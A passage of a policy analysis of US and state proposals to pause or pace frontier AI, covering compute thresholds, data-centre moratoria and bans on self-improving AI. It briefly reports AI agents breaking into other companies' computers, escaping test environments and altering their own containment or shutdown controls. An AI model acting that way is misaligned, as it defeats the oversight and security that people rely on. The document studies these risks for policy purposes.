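The distinction is also less sharp than it looks. Hubinger wrote that the best way to achieve a full stop would probably be through RSPs with thresholds that are "essentially impossible to meet". His own plan would make a company whose models might be able to take over from humans wait until researchers understood how those models work internally well enough to rule out deception. In 2023 nobody knew how long that would take. A law with that condition would be formally temporary, but a developer who thought the problem insoluble could reasonably call it a ban.

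A reader who returned to Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 doubted that voluntary commitments would make a company stop on its own until it reached a reasonable level of safety. The reader thought RSPs could be "pauses done right" only if governments, probably acting together, made them compulsory. Hubinger replied that his plan had always included governments turning the policies into regulation. He was right, but the post's title suggests a stronger claim, which was harder to defend by February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause and no government had made such a commitment binding.

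If Congress did put an RSP into law, the law would pass the prohibition test, but it would forbid nothing that anyone was doing until a model reached the specified ability, at which point it would become a pause. Such a law might have no effect for years and then stop a developer overnight, so it would be misleading to call it weak because nothing happened on the day it passed.

### Pacing and braking

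By the summer of 2026, many people inside the AI companies wanted a slowdown but avoided the word "pause". In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

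News outlets disagreed about how close the letter came to calling for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", treating the two as much the same. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for later coordination and were not asking anyone to change pace now. The letter's text supports The Decoder and Mowshowitz. A law that did exactly what the letter requests would fund research and diplomacy and fail all four tests.

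In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed, explains that he and most of the signatories he knows would use the tools for a temporary slowdown, "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate". The slowdown is relative to a baseline in which, as the signatories expect, AI systems take over much of AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Suppose that progress would otherwise reach five times today's rate and a law held it to twice today's rate. Progress would be 60 per cent below the baseline, which easily passes the effect test, but the public would still see AI improving twice as fast as before. Hardly anyone would call that a pause, which seems to me the best reason not to define a pause by the effect test alone.

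*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" more exactly, as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed" in one country or internationally. A pause would then be a form of pacing with the level set at that of today's best model. If the level were higher, developers could keep improving their models until they reached it. A bill's sponsors can therefore turn a pause into a looser form of pacing, or the reverse, by changing the specified level.

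Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguishes slowing AI development from halting it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve AI, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps: first, evaluators with employee-level access; second, joint standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies; and third, coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

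Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in the pause proposals of 2023, asking "What would you do with the extra time?" He argued that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and another year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to the surgical pause's argument about timing, and Amodei shares its concern with keeping America's lead. Unlike the surgical pause, his plan lets developers continue training during the extra time.

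Amodei is blunter in his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He also proposes legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Depending on its wording, such a limit could be a pause under the prohibition test. A rule that each developer must wait six months between frontier training runs would qualify because it forbids a defined step for a defined time, whereas a duty to test each model more thoroughly would not, even though the testing might take just as long.

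The objection about authoritarian states applies only to a unilateral pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters, and presumes that he would not. The request is fair because the answer would show whether Amodei objects to halting development at all or only to halting before others do. If companies can build AI safely, as Amodei believes, a worldwide halt would give up the benefits for little gain. Readers who doubt that belief have less reason to prefer pacing if rivals would pause too.

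Sanders rejects the gentler version. "You don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes," he said of a car heading for a cliff, in a press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate. In an Associated Press interview about the same bill, he put it more mildly: "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down.'" Casar reassured reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," according to Scripps News. The sponsors have therefore described the same bill as anything from an emergency stop to a slowdown that users would scarcely notice.

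Under the label test, Sanders's bill is a pause and a law on Amodei's principles would not be. Here the labels reflect a real difference, since Sanders would forbid training above a threshold until a regulator is ready, while Amodei would let it continue under supervision. But both men have reasons other than precision for their choice of words. Sanders needs to alarm voters, and Amodei runs a company that trains frontier models. In November, the same month Amodei called pausing undesirable, Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run, and a UA.News headline called the delay a "six-week pause".

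### Polls on a pause

Lawmakers may call a law a pause because they expect the word to appeal to voters. American polls show majorities in favour of a pause, but each pollster asked about something slightly different.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and found that 51 per cent supported "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems". YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and found support of 58 to 61 per cent. The six-month limit or the words "some kinds" may have reassured people, but the gap is weak evidence for either explanation because the two pollsters used different samples and introductions.

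The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, offers a slightly better comparison because it asked about both ideas. It found 61.1 per cent support for a pause and 71.0 per cent for government regulation that "slows down AI development". About one person in ten seems to have supported slowing AI but not pausing it. That is consistent with the wording used by Amodei and in the July letter, since "slow" sounds milder than "pause".

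The Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a prohibition on superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside its October 2025 statement. In it, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept a long pause with people who want a permanent ban. The first group might well oppose the permanent ban in Sanders's bill, so the survey is good evidence of unease but much weaker evidence of support for that ban.

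We can infer little from these figures about how strongly people feel. In the Rethink Priorities survey, only 4 per cent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. The 2023 polls also predate news of AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, and support may well have grown since. But the main problem is that the pollsters did not tell people what would continue during a pause. Someone who said yes might have been thinking of the training halt, the data-centre halt or the end of ChatGPT. A pollster could test how much the word "pause" matters by describing the same bill to everyone, but calling it a pause for half the sample and a licensing law for the rest.

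### Which test to use

The prohibition test works best for reading bills. A lawyer can apply most of it the day a bill is introduced by checking what the text forbids and whether the prohibition has an end. The phrase "would otherwise happen" requires a forecast, but only of whether somebody was about to take the forbidden step. The effect test requires a forecast of the whole field with and without the law, and the frontier test requires an agreed way to measure which system is the most capable.

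By these tests, a *pause* is a temporary legal stop on a defined step of AI development. A *partial pause* covers only some activities, systems, developers or places, so other AI development continues. Nearly every serious proposal since 2023 is partial. A prohibition with no built-in end is a *ban*. A rule that requires developers to get permission case by case is an *approval requirement*, even if permission comes slowly.

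The frontier and effect tests are still worth applying to a bill that meets this definition. The frontier test shows whether the most capable AI can keep advancing during the pause, and the effect test shows how much time the pause gains. Without them, the word "pause" covers too much, since a two-week stop on a single kind of training run would qualify. It also leaves out some laws that could halt frontier training indefinitely, such as a licensing law under which the government never hires anyone to read the applications.

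## Which activities a bill stops

When a law forbids one step of AI development, developers move staff, chips and money to the steps that remain legal. A company barred from pre-training new models can do more reinforcement learning on its current one, and a ban on releasing a model still lets the company use it internally. A ban's effect depends largely on these substitutes. Two bills from 2026 each focus on one activity. Senator Sanders's AI Data Center Moratorium Act would halt construction of the buildings that house AI chips, and Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit AI systems from improving themselves.

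### Building data centres

Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 25 March 2026, six months before his bill on superintelligence. The findings in S. 4214 quote the 2023 letter, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction, but the bill forbids construction. Nobody could "commence or proceed" with building or upgrading an AI data centre, so work on half-finished sites would stop too.

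A site, with its buildings and fixed equipment, counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of these conditions:

- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it has either liquid cooling or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

AI chips sit close together and run hot, so an inspector can usually recognise an AI site by its racks and cooling, without looking at the software. "At scale" is vaguer because the bill gives no number for it. Adjoining plots under one owner count as one site, which prevents a company from splitting a campus into 19-megawatt sites to stay below the power threshold.

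Existing data centres meet the definition, but the bill forbids only building and upgrading them. Running them stays legal, and they can train very large models. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak, achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. A 20-megawatt site then holds about 14,000 chips:

14,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 5.6 × 10^18 operations per second

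At that rate, the site needs about three weeks to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in Sanders's later bill. Big campuses are much faster. According to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026), Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, by September, and the research organisation Epoch AI puts their capacity at 618 megawatts. On the same assumptions, the six buildings would reach the threshold in about 16 hours.

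Developers could also move chips from serving customers to training, rent space in other companies' existing sites, or find methods that need less compute. It is less clear whether they could replace old chips with better ones, because the bill does not define "upgrading". The term surely covers filling a hall with a new generation of chips but not swapping a broken chip for an identical one. But manufacturers discontinue old chips, so after a few years the only available replacement may be a faster one.

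A company about to open a new site would notice the stop within weeks. If the bill had become law in September, for example, Oracle could not have finished the last two buildings at Abilene. A company with spare capacity might not notice for a year or more.

The moratorium would end only after Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions. The laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and ensure that the public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate. They would have to bar new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, require the centres to create union jobs, and let affected communities reject them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

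Meeting all of these conditions could take many years, but one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium before they are met. The conditions are better understood as a bargaining position, in which the industry can resume building once the public has its protections. Despite the word "moratorium" in its title, S. 4214 is a ban by the definitions in the previous section, because only a new law can lift it.

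The bill contains no fines or prison terms, but it would let the energy secretary issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill is still with the Senate Commerce Committee and, like the superintelligence bill, will expire at the end of this Congress unless it passes.

### Local and state stops on data centres

Towns and states have stopped data centres, but Congress has not. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November and took the restrictive side in 40. Only 20 of the 40 results forbid construction: five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Nine were non-binding. Sanders's figure of 46 out of 47 communities matches Bonatesta's count if he added six local votes from earlier in the year, but that count is of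 measures, not communities, and Wilmington, Ohio, accounts for four of them.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the voters' main concerns as energy bills, land use and local control. Angela Huffman helped organise opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, where nearly 77 per cent voted for a ban. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports her saying that she does not oppose AI. However, La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* includes fear of losing jobs to AI among opponents' reasons, alongside power, water and air pollution.

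These aims affect what the measures forbid. A Kansas measure described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A developer could build a huge training site there by installing a cooling system that recycles water, while a smaller site that exceeded the water limit would be illegal. The usual limit in the Midwest is 25 megawatts, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, and this limit roughly separates ordinary data centres from giant ones.

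A local ban applies only within the town, so developers can look for land elsewhere. State law often protects projects that have already been approved. The National Law Review also cites early market evidence that existing capacity is becoming more valuable as new sites get harder to open. Local bans may therefore help frontier developers that already have large data centres, at the expense of newcomers.

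State-wide stops are harder to avoid. New York has halted construction of large data centres for up to a year while it writes rules to protect the environment and the grid, according to the Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). New Mexico may follow. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised an executive order on her first day in office, and that lawmakers are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months. If many large states did the same, developers would eventually run short of sites, whatever reasons lawmakers had for acting.

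Texas paused approvals, but construction continued. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid. Projects could lose grid access if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Abbott paused grid approvals during the audit, and on 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to withhold permits as well, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

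Projects that already had approvals could continue. Epoch AI estimates that the last two Abilene buildings came online around 1 November, during the freeze, though Oracle has not confirmed this. Other companies planned to generate their own electricity, which avoids relying on the grid but still requires air permits. Kern cites a report by two campaign groups that the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects for data centres within days of Abbott's letter. Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits.

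The agency returned to normal reviews on 16 November. It has since issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid operator is due to report its findings on 10 December. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a new moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. Abbott did not demand any information about what the data centres would compute, so a company could train a model, however dangerous, at a site that passed the audit.

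The data-centre bill that has moved furthest in Congress has similar aims and wouldn't stop anyone from building data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill, which would change federal permitting and have regulators protect electricity customers from data-centre costs (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Making and exporting chips

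A stop on chip-making would take effect slowly but would be hard to get around. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so Congress could forbid American companies to order or import them but could not close the factories by itself. Developers would keep the chips they own, which last for years. Unless the law also blocked deliveries, they would receive chips already in production for some months. After that, new data centres would have no chips. Total capacity would eventually shrink because existing data centres could not replace chips that wore out. Developers could best respond by getting more out of each chip.

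Neither Sanders nor Khanna proposes to stop chip production, although Khanna's planned agency would regulate the advanced chips that AI companies use. S. 4214 would require the commerce secretary to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The bill's definition of hardware includes all semiconductors and any product that contains them, so ordinary laptops are excluded only because the restriction is limited to those uses. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, mentions only "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware", which is narrower than the bill's wording.

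Probably no country has all the laws on the list, which includes sharing AI companies' wealth and creating union jobs at data centres. The United States doesn't have them either. At first, the clause would therefore cut off nearly every country, including close allies. It would also stop American companies from getting around a ban on construction at home by shipping their chips to Canada or the Persian Gulf. It would have less effect on chips that never pass through the United States, unless American export law already covers them.

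Export controls on their own can help American developers. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push for stricter controls on chip sales in the year-end defence bill, after a scandal involving the head of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. If Nvidia cannot sell a chip to China, it can sell it to a company in California, which may then train models faster. Under S. 4214, that company would have no new data centre to put the chip in.

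### Pre-training and further training

A bill that stops pre-training would prevent developers from making new base models, the models this stage produces. Developers could still improve their existing base models, and they could use the chips reserved for pre-training for reinforcement learning instead. The public might therefore see little change at first. A new base model normally goes through months of further training and testing before release, so customers would not notice the missing models until several months after the stop.

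Anthropic's six-week postponement in November was a short, voluntary stop of this type. If the company used the chips for other work in the meantime, the postponement may have delayed its next model by close to six weeks but set back its research as a whole by less.

The law would also have to define pre-training, because it is mathematically almost the same as later training. A developer could enlarge last year's model, train it on another ten trillion tokens and call this further training. A limit on the computation added to a model, whatever the training is called, would be harder to evade than a ban on "pre-training".

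If a bill stops only the further training of base models, developers could still produce base models but could not turn them into reliable assistants or agents. They could compensate a little with careful instructions and outside software. They could also stockpile base models and finish them all when the stop ended.

Customers would notice a stop on further training sooner than a stop on pre-training, because a company can improve an existing product with a few weeks of reinforcement learning. It would also harm safety, because developers use further training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and would have no other thorough way to correct one that misbehaved. OpenAI's stops in August and September applied to reinforcement learning because the company was worried about agents escaping from their test environments, a danger that arises when a model acts during training. If lawmakers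 had the same worry, a stop on pre-training would not address it.

### Using AI to do AI research

Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September by sharing a summary with CNBC. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes the summary's main points but notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not seen the bill. By early December the bill still seemed to have no published text or number, so the exact wording of its central prohibition is unknown.

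According to the summary, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or that independently change their core objectives or their containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* calls it "at least a temporary ban". Because the agency must approve the activity as well as write the rules, the ban would probably be replaced by an approval requirement. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models in general. If companies needed a licence before the agency could issue one, the bill would temporarily stop all training and deployment that requires a licence, including work unrelated to self-improvement.

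IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that on NBC the day before, Khanna had described self-improving AI as "AI that can train itself", which he said "we don't have the capability to do right now". If he is right, the ban would stop nothing on the day it passed and would take effect only when a company was about to build such a system. Read literally, though, "AI that can train itself" may already exist. In reinforcement learning, the grader is often a program or another model, and no human has to be involved in any single step. Khanna presumably means something more independent than that, and the bill would have to define it.

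Most software engineers at AI companies already get help from AI, so the hard part is separating that help from automated research. Three uses of a model inside a company illustrate the difference.

- *Coding help.* An engineer asks the model to repair the program that loads training data, reads the repair and installs it.
- *Overnight search.* The model invents 200 changes to the training method and tests each one on a small model. In the morning, a researcher picks the best.
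- *Closed loop.* The model picks the best change itself and starts training its own successor, which will do the same.

A law could draw the line in at least three ways.

| | Coding help | Overnight search | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI research without human review | legal | depends on what counts as review | illegal |
| No AI-written changes to how a frontier model is trained | illegal | illegal once the company adopts a change | illegal |
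| A named person must approve every large training run | legal | legal | legal only if someone approves each run |

The rule on human review fits Khanna's title best, but companies could comply in name only, for example by having a researcher approve 200 changes in an hour without really examining them. The rule against AI-written changes is clear, but it would outlaw a lot of ordinary work, and inspectors would struggle to tell which lines of a program a person had written. The approval rule is the easiest to enforce, because large training runs use many chips and leave records. However, it allows the overnight search, which may produce most of the speed-up.

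A workable law would probably combine an approval rule for large runs with a cap on the computation AI systems may use for experiments that no person has chosen. Developers would respond by putting people back into the process and having AI do as much as the limit allows. That would slow them down, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

A bill from Representative George Whitesides, also a California Democrat, might help answer that. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of "work completed without human review", according to a summary from his office. It would not forbid any activity. The figures would show how close companies are to the closed loop and how much a stricter rule would burden them. But the companies would produce the estimates themselves, and they would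 have a reason to count a cursory check as a review if a ban depended on the result.

The ban on models that change their own containment or shutdown controls is easier to apply. These controls are identifiable settings and programs, so a company can log every change and an inspector can check who or what made it.

How soon a ban has an effect depends on which activities it covers. A ban on AI coding help would disrupt work immediately. A ban on only the closed loop might have no visible effect for years, but would then matter a great deal if AI research was about to speed up without people. The Sanders and Casar bill also bans recursive self-improvement, which raises the same problem of definition.

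### Internal use and release

A company's staff use a model for months before customers can. If a law stops only the release, the company can keep training the model, use it for research, and sell older products. Customers would notice the stop at once, but the company would feel it only later, through lost revenue. In the short run, the law could speed up the company's research, because chips that would have served customers would be free for experiments. The gap between the models companies have and the models the public knows about would widen.

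The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is one bill whose coverage depends on whether a system has been released. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing. The shutdown power might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

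S. 4214 has a similar gap in its end condition. The laws that could lift the moratorium must require federal approval before companies release AI products, but they need not restrict training or internal use. Congress could meet that condition and still leave a company free to build a superintelligence for its own purposes.

A stop on internal use would close that gap, but it is difficult to write. Testing a model and training it by reinforcement both require running it, so a complete stop would end safety testing and much of further training. The bill would need an exception for testing, but a company could describe a lot of research as testing. During a stop, staff could use an older model or buy access to a competitor's. The stop would affect their work the same day, as it presumably did for OpenAI's researchers in July when the company cut off part of its internal inference.

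### Which stops reach capability development directly

Stops on pre-training, further training and automated AI research directly forbid the work that makes models more capable or finds better ways to build them. A stop on internal use partly restricts this work, because it takes away a tool that researchers use to build the next model. Stops on data centres and chips limit the supply of computing power, and a stop on release limits income. Either shortage can slow development considerably over time, but a developer that already has enough chips and money can at first train exactly as before.

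A direct ban on one stage of development can still be weak if the next stage is allowed. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers several stages at once, so companies could not move chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning on another large model. The Standard reports that the pause also bars deploying unreleased systems. The effect of that bar depends on what "deploy" means. If it means offering a model to customers, a company with a finished but unreleased model could keep using it internally during the pause to design a successor, which it would train afterwards. Only the bill's separate ban on recursive self-improvement might prevent this.

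## Which systems and developers a bill covers

A bill can forbid every stage of training and still not affect most developers, because its prohibition applies only to the systems it defines. Sanders and Casar would pause work on models above 10^25 operations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would create a federal testing programme, sets the threshold at 10^26. By mid-2025, at least 33 published models had probably passed the lower threshold, but only a few had passed the higher one.

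Lawmakers can also define the covered systems by their capabilities or by how much money the developer has, or they can let an agency define them. Coverage is harder to define for a pause than for most regulation, because the law has to identify a model before anyone has built it.

### The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which went on sale in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. It estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26, or 22 times as many. Grok 3 is above both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. GPT-4 is at twice the lower threshold and about a fifth of the higher one, so a pause at 10^25 would stop developers from training models with half as much compute as GPT-4.

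Epoch's list of models at or above 10^25 operations ends in mid-2025. It gives a figure for 25 of the 33 models, and of those 25, only Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. Epoch calls the figure for Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true total could be as low as 5 × 10^25. The eight models without a figure include strong ones such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between one and ten of the listed models were therefore above 10^26.

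Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations also brings in different kinds of developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, the French start-up Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia. Three of the 33 models on the list are video generators. A bill that only counts operations would pause them too, even though they are clearly not early forms of superintelligence.

Most figures for later years are forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers the 10^26 threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 10^25. The two count slightly different things because Epoch includes only models that are notable in some way, such as for their performance or cost.

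| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, Epoch AI's list | 33 | 2 with a figure |
| Start of 2027, Epoch AI's forecast | no figure | about 30 (range 10 to 80) |
| End of 2028, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 103 to 306 | no figure |
| 2030, Epoch AI's forecast | no figure | 235 (range 61 to 528) |

The most recent evidence on the lower threshold is a journalist's summary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months.

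The forecasts for 10^26 may be too high. Epoch AI's central forecast assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold every year, but the largest run that Epoch knew of in July 2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, barely more than Grok 3. One explanation, from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that a run of 10^27 operations would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. But developers keep most of their totals secret, so larger runs may have taken place.

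That secrecy makes a compute threshold hard to check from outside. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch infers the total from the model's test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method gives 1.5 × 10^25 for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, whose true total was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator using that method would have paused a legal model. But the developer knows its own total, so the law could require it to keep records and let inspectors compare them with the data centre's records.

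A bill can also limit the speed of the computer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^20 operations per second as a common figure in regulatory proposals, alongside a training total of 10^25 operations. Reaching that speed takes 100,000 of the chips in the previous section's example, which each peak at 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent efficiency, they would perform 10^25 operations in about three days. The 20-megawatt site in that example has only a seventh of the speed and would take about three weeks. A speed limit alone would not cover that site, so a pause needs a limit on the training total as well.

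### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

A fixed threshold catches more and more models as developers spend more. Epoch AI counted two models above 10^23 operations in 2020, and over 40 more came out in 2023 alone. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, a threshold that starts level with the largest run is down to a tenth of it in about 18 months:

log 10 ÷ log 4.6 ≈ 1.5 years

At the same time, the threshold misses increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from a decade of language models, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, if a model takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today, a developer could train an equally capable one in two years with 5 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

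How an agency would have to adjust the threshold for these trends depends on which models it wants to keep covering. A regulator that wants a manageable workload would prefer to raise the threshold almost fivefold a year, which would keep coverage to the few largest models. A pause that aims to stop anyone from going beyond today's ability needs to keep covering every model of a given ability, so the agency would have to lower the threshold nearly threefold a year.

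The European Union has argued over this choice since 2025. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra safety duties but can continue training. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out that lowering the threshold would be a way to account for the effect of DeepSeek, the Chinese company that showed how cheaply a developer could train a strong model.

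Giving an agency the power to update a threshold does not guarantee that it will. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review". As of April 2026, Bertuzzi reported, it had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

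Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI. They recommend a predictable review schedule and a *purpose clause* that defines what the agency's changes should achieve. The Sanders and Casar bill has a secretary adjust the threshold every year. A purpose clause in that bill could let the secretary lower the threshold during the pause but not raise it.

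Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts set the new compute threshold by running a broad set of ability tests and lowering it whenever a model matches an old score with less compute. If the best model at 10^25 operations scores 80, and a year later another model scores 80 with 4 × 10^24, the threshold would drop to 4 × 10^24 or below. The proposal includes a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

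### Distilled, retrained and combined models

The reach of a compute threshold also depends on which operations count toward each model's total. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. Training the large model might take 10^26 operations and training the small one 5 × 10^24, but the small one may do nearly as well at many tasks. If a bill counted each model's training separately, a pause at 10^25 operations would cover only the large model, and companies could keep distilling the large models they already had and selling better small ones.

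Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to add the large model's operations to the small model's total. But many developers use another company's chatbot to write part of their training data and cannot find out how much compute went into it, so they could break the law without knowing.

A similar question is whether further training counts toward the threshold. A model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning passes 10^25 only if the law adds the two. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, does add them. But adding them has an odd result for small users. If a hospital downloads Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and uses another 10^20 to adapt it to medical notes, the hospital has a model above the 10^25 threshold after adding only about three millionths of the total.

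European guidelines avoid this by generally making an outside company responsible for a modified model only if it adds more than a third of the original compute. That works for a law about paperwork, but under a pause it would let the hospital, or anyone else, add 1.2 × 10^25 operations to Llama, which is enough to train a covered model from scratch.

Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, although R1 made the company famous. Grouping variants this way keeps the count manageable, but Epoch acknowledges that some could be significant in their own right. Arnold and Bernardo would base coverage of variants on the rule's purpose. If a rule mainly requires documentation, one set of documents can cover a whole family of similar models, but a rule meant to prevent a danger, as a pause is, may have to cover distilled and modified versions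 too.

Developers can also combine models. Three models of 6 × 10^24 operations each are legal separately, but if one writes a program and the others check it, together they may do the work of a larger model. A bill that adds up their operations has to define when several models count as one system, much as the data-centre moratorium treats adjoining plots as one site.

### Revenue and spending

Some bills base coverage partly on training cost or the developer's revenue. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Its successor, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose models exceed the same computing threshold and whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

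A spending limit works like a compute threshold that rises by itself. If renting one of the chips in the earlier example costs $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

By the same arithmetic, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price of computing halves, a developer can train a model with twice as many operations without reaching the limit. That suits a law meant for the few richest companies, but it would gradually undo a pause.

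A revenue limit is easy to check and protects small firms, but it misses companies that have investors and no customers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded to build what Sanders wants to ban, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A limit on research spending would cover it, but would lead to accounting disputes over what counts as research. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds to developer-level ones for the most advanced models, because the special risks come from the models, while the companies that build them vary widely.

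### Measured ability

Lawmakers worried about what a model can do could base coverage on tests of its abilities. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as a first filter and then testing the models above the compute threshold, since test results are closer to the actual risk and stay relevant longer. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept tests as a way to adjust the threshold but reject them as the main way to decide coverage, because evaluators can only look for dangers they have thought of.

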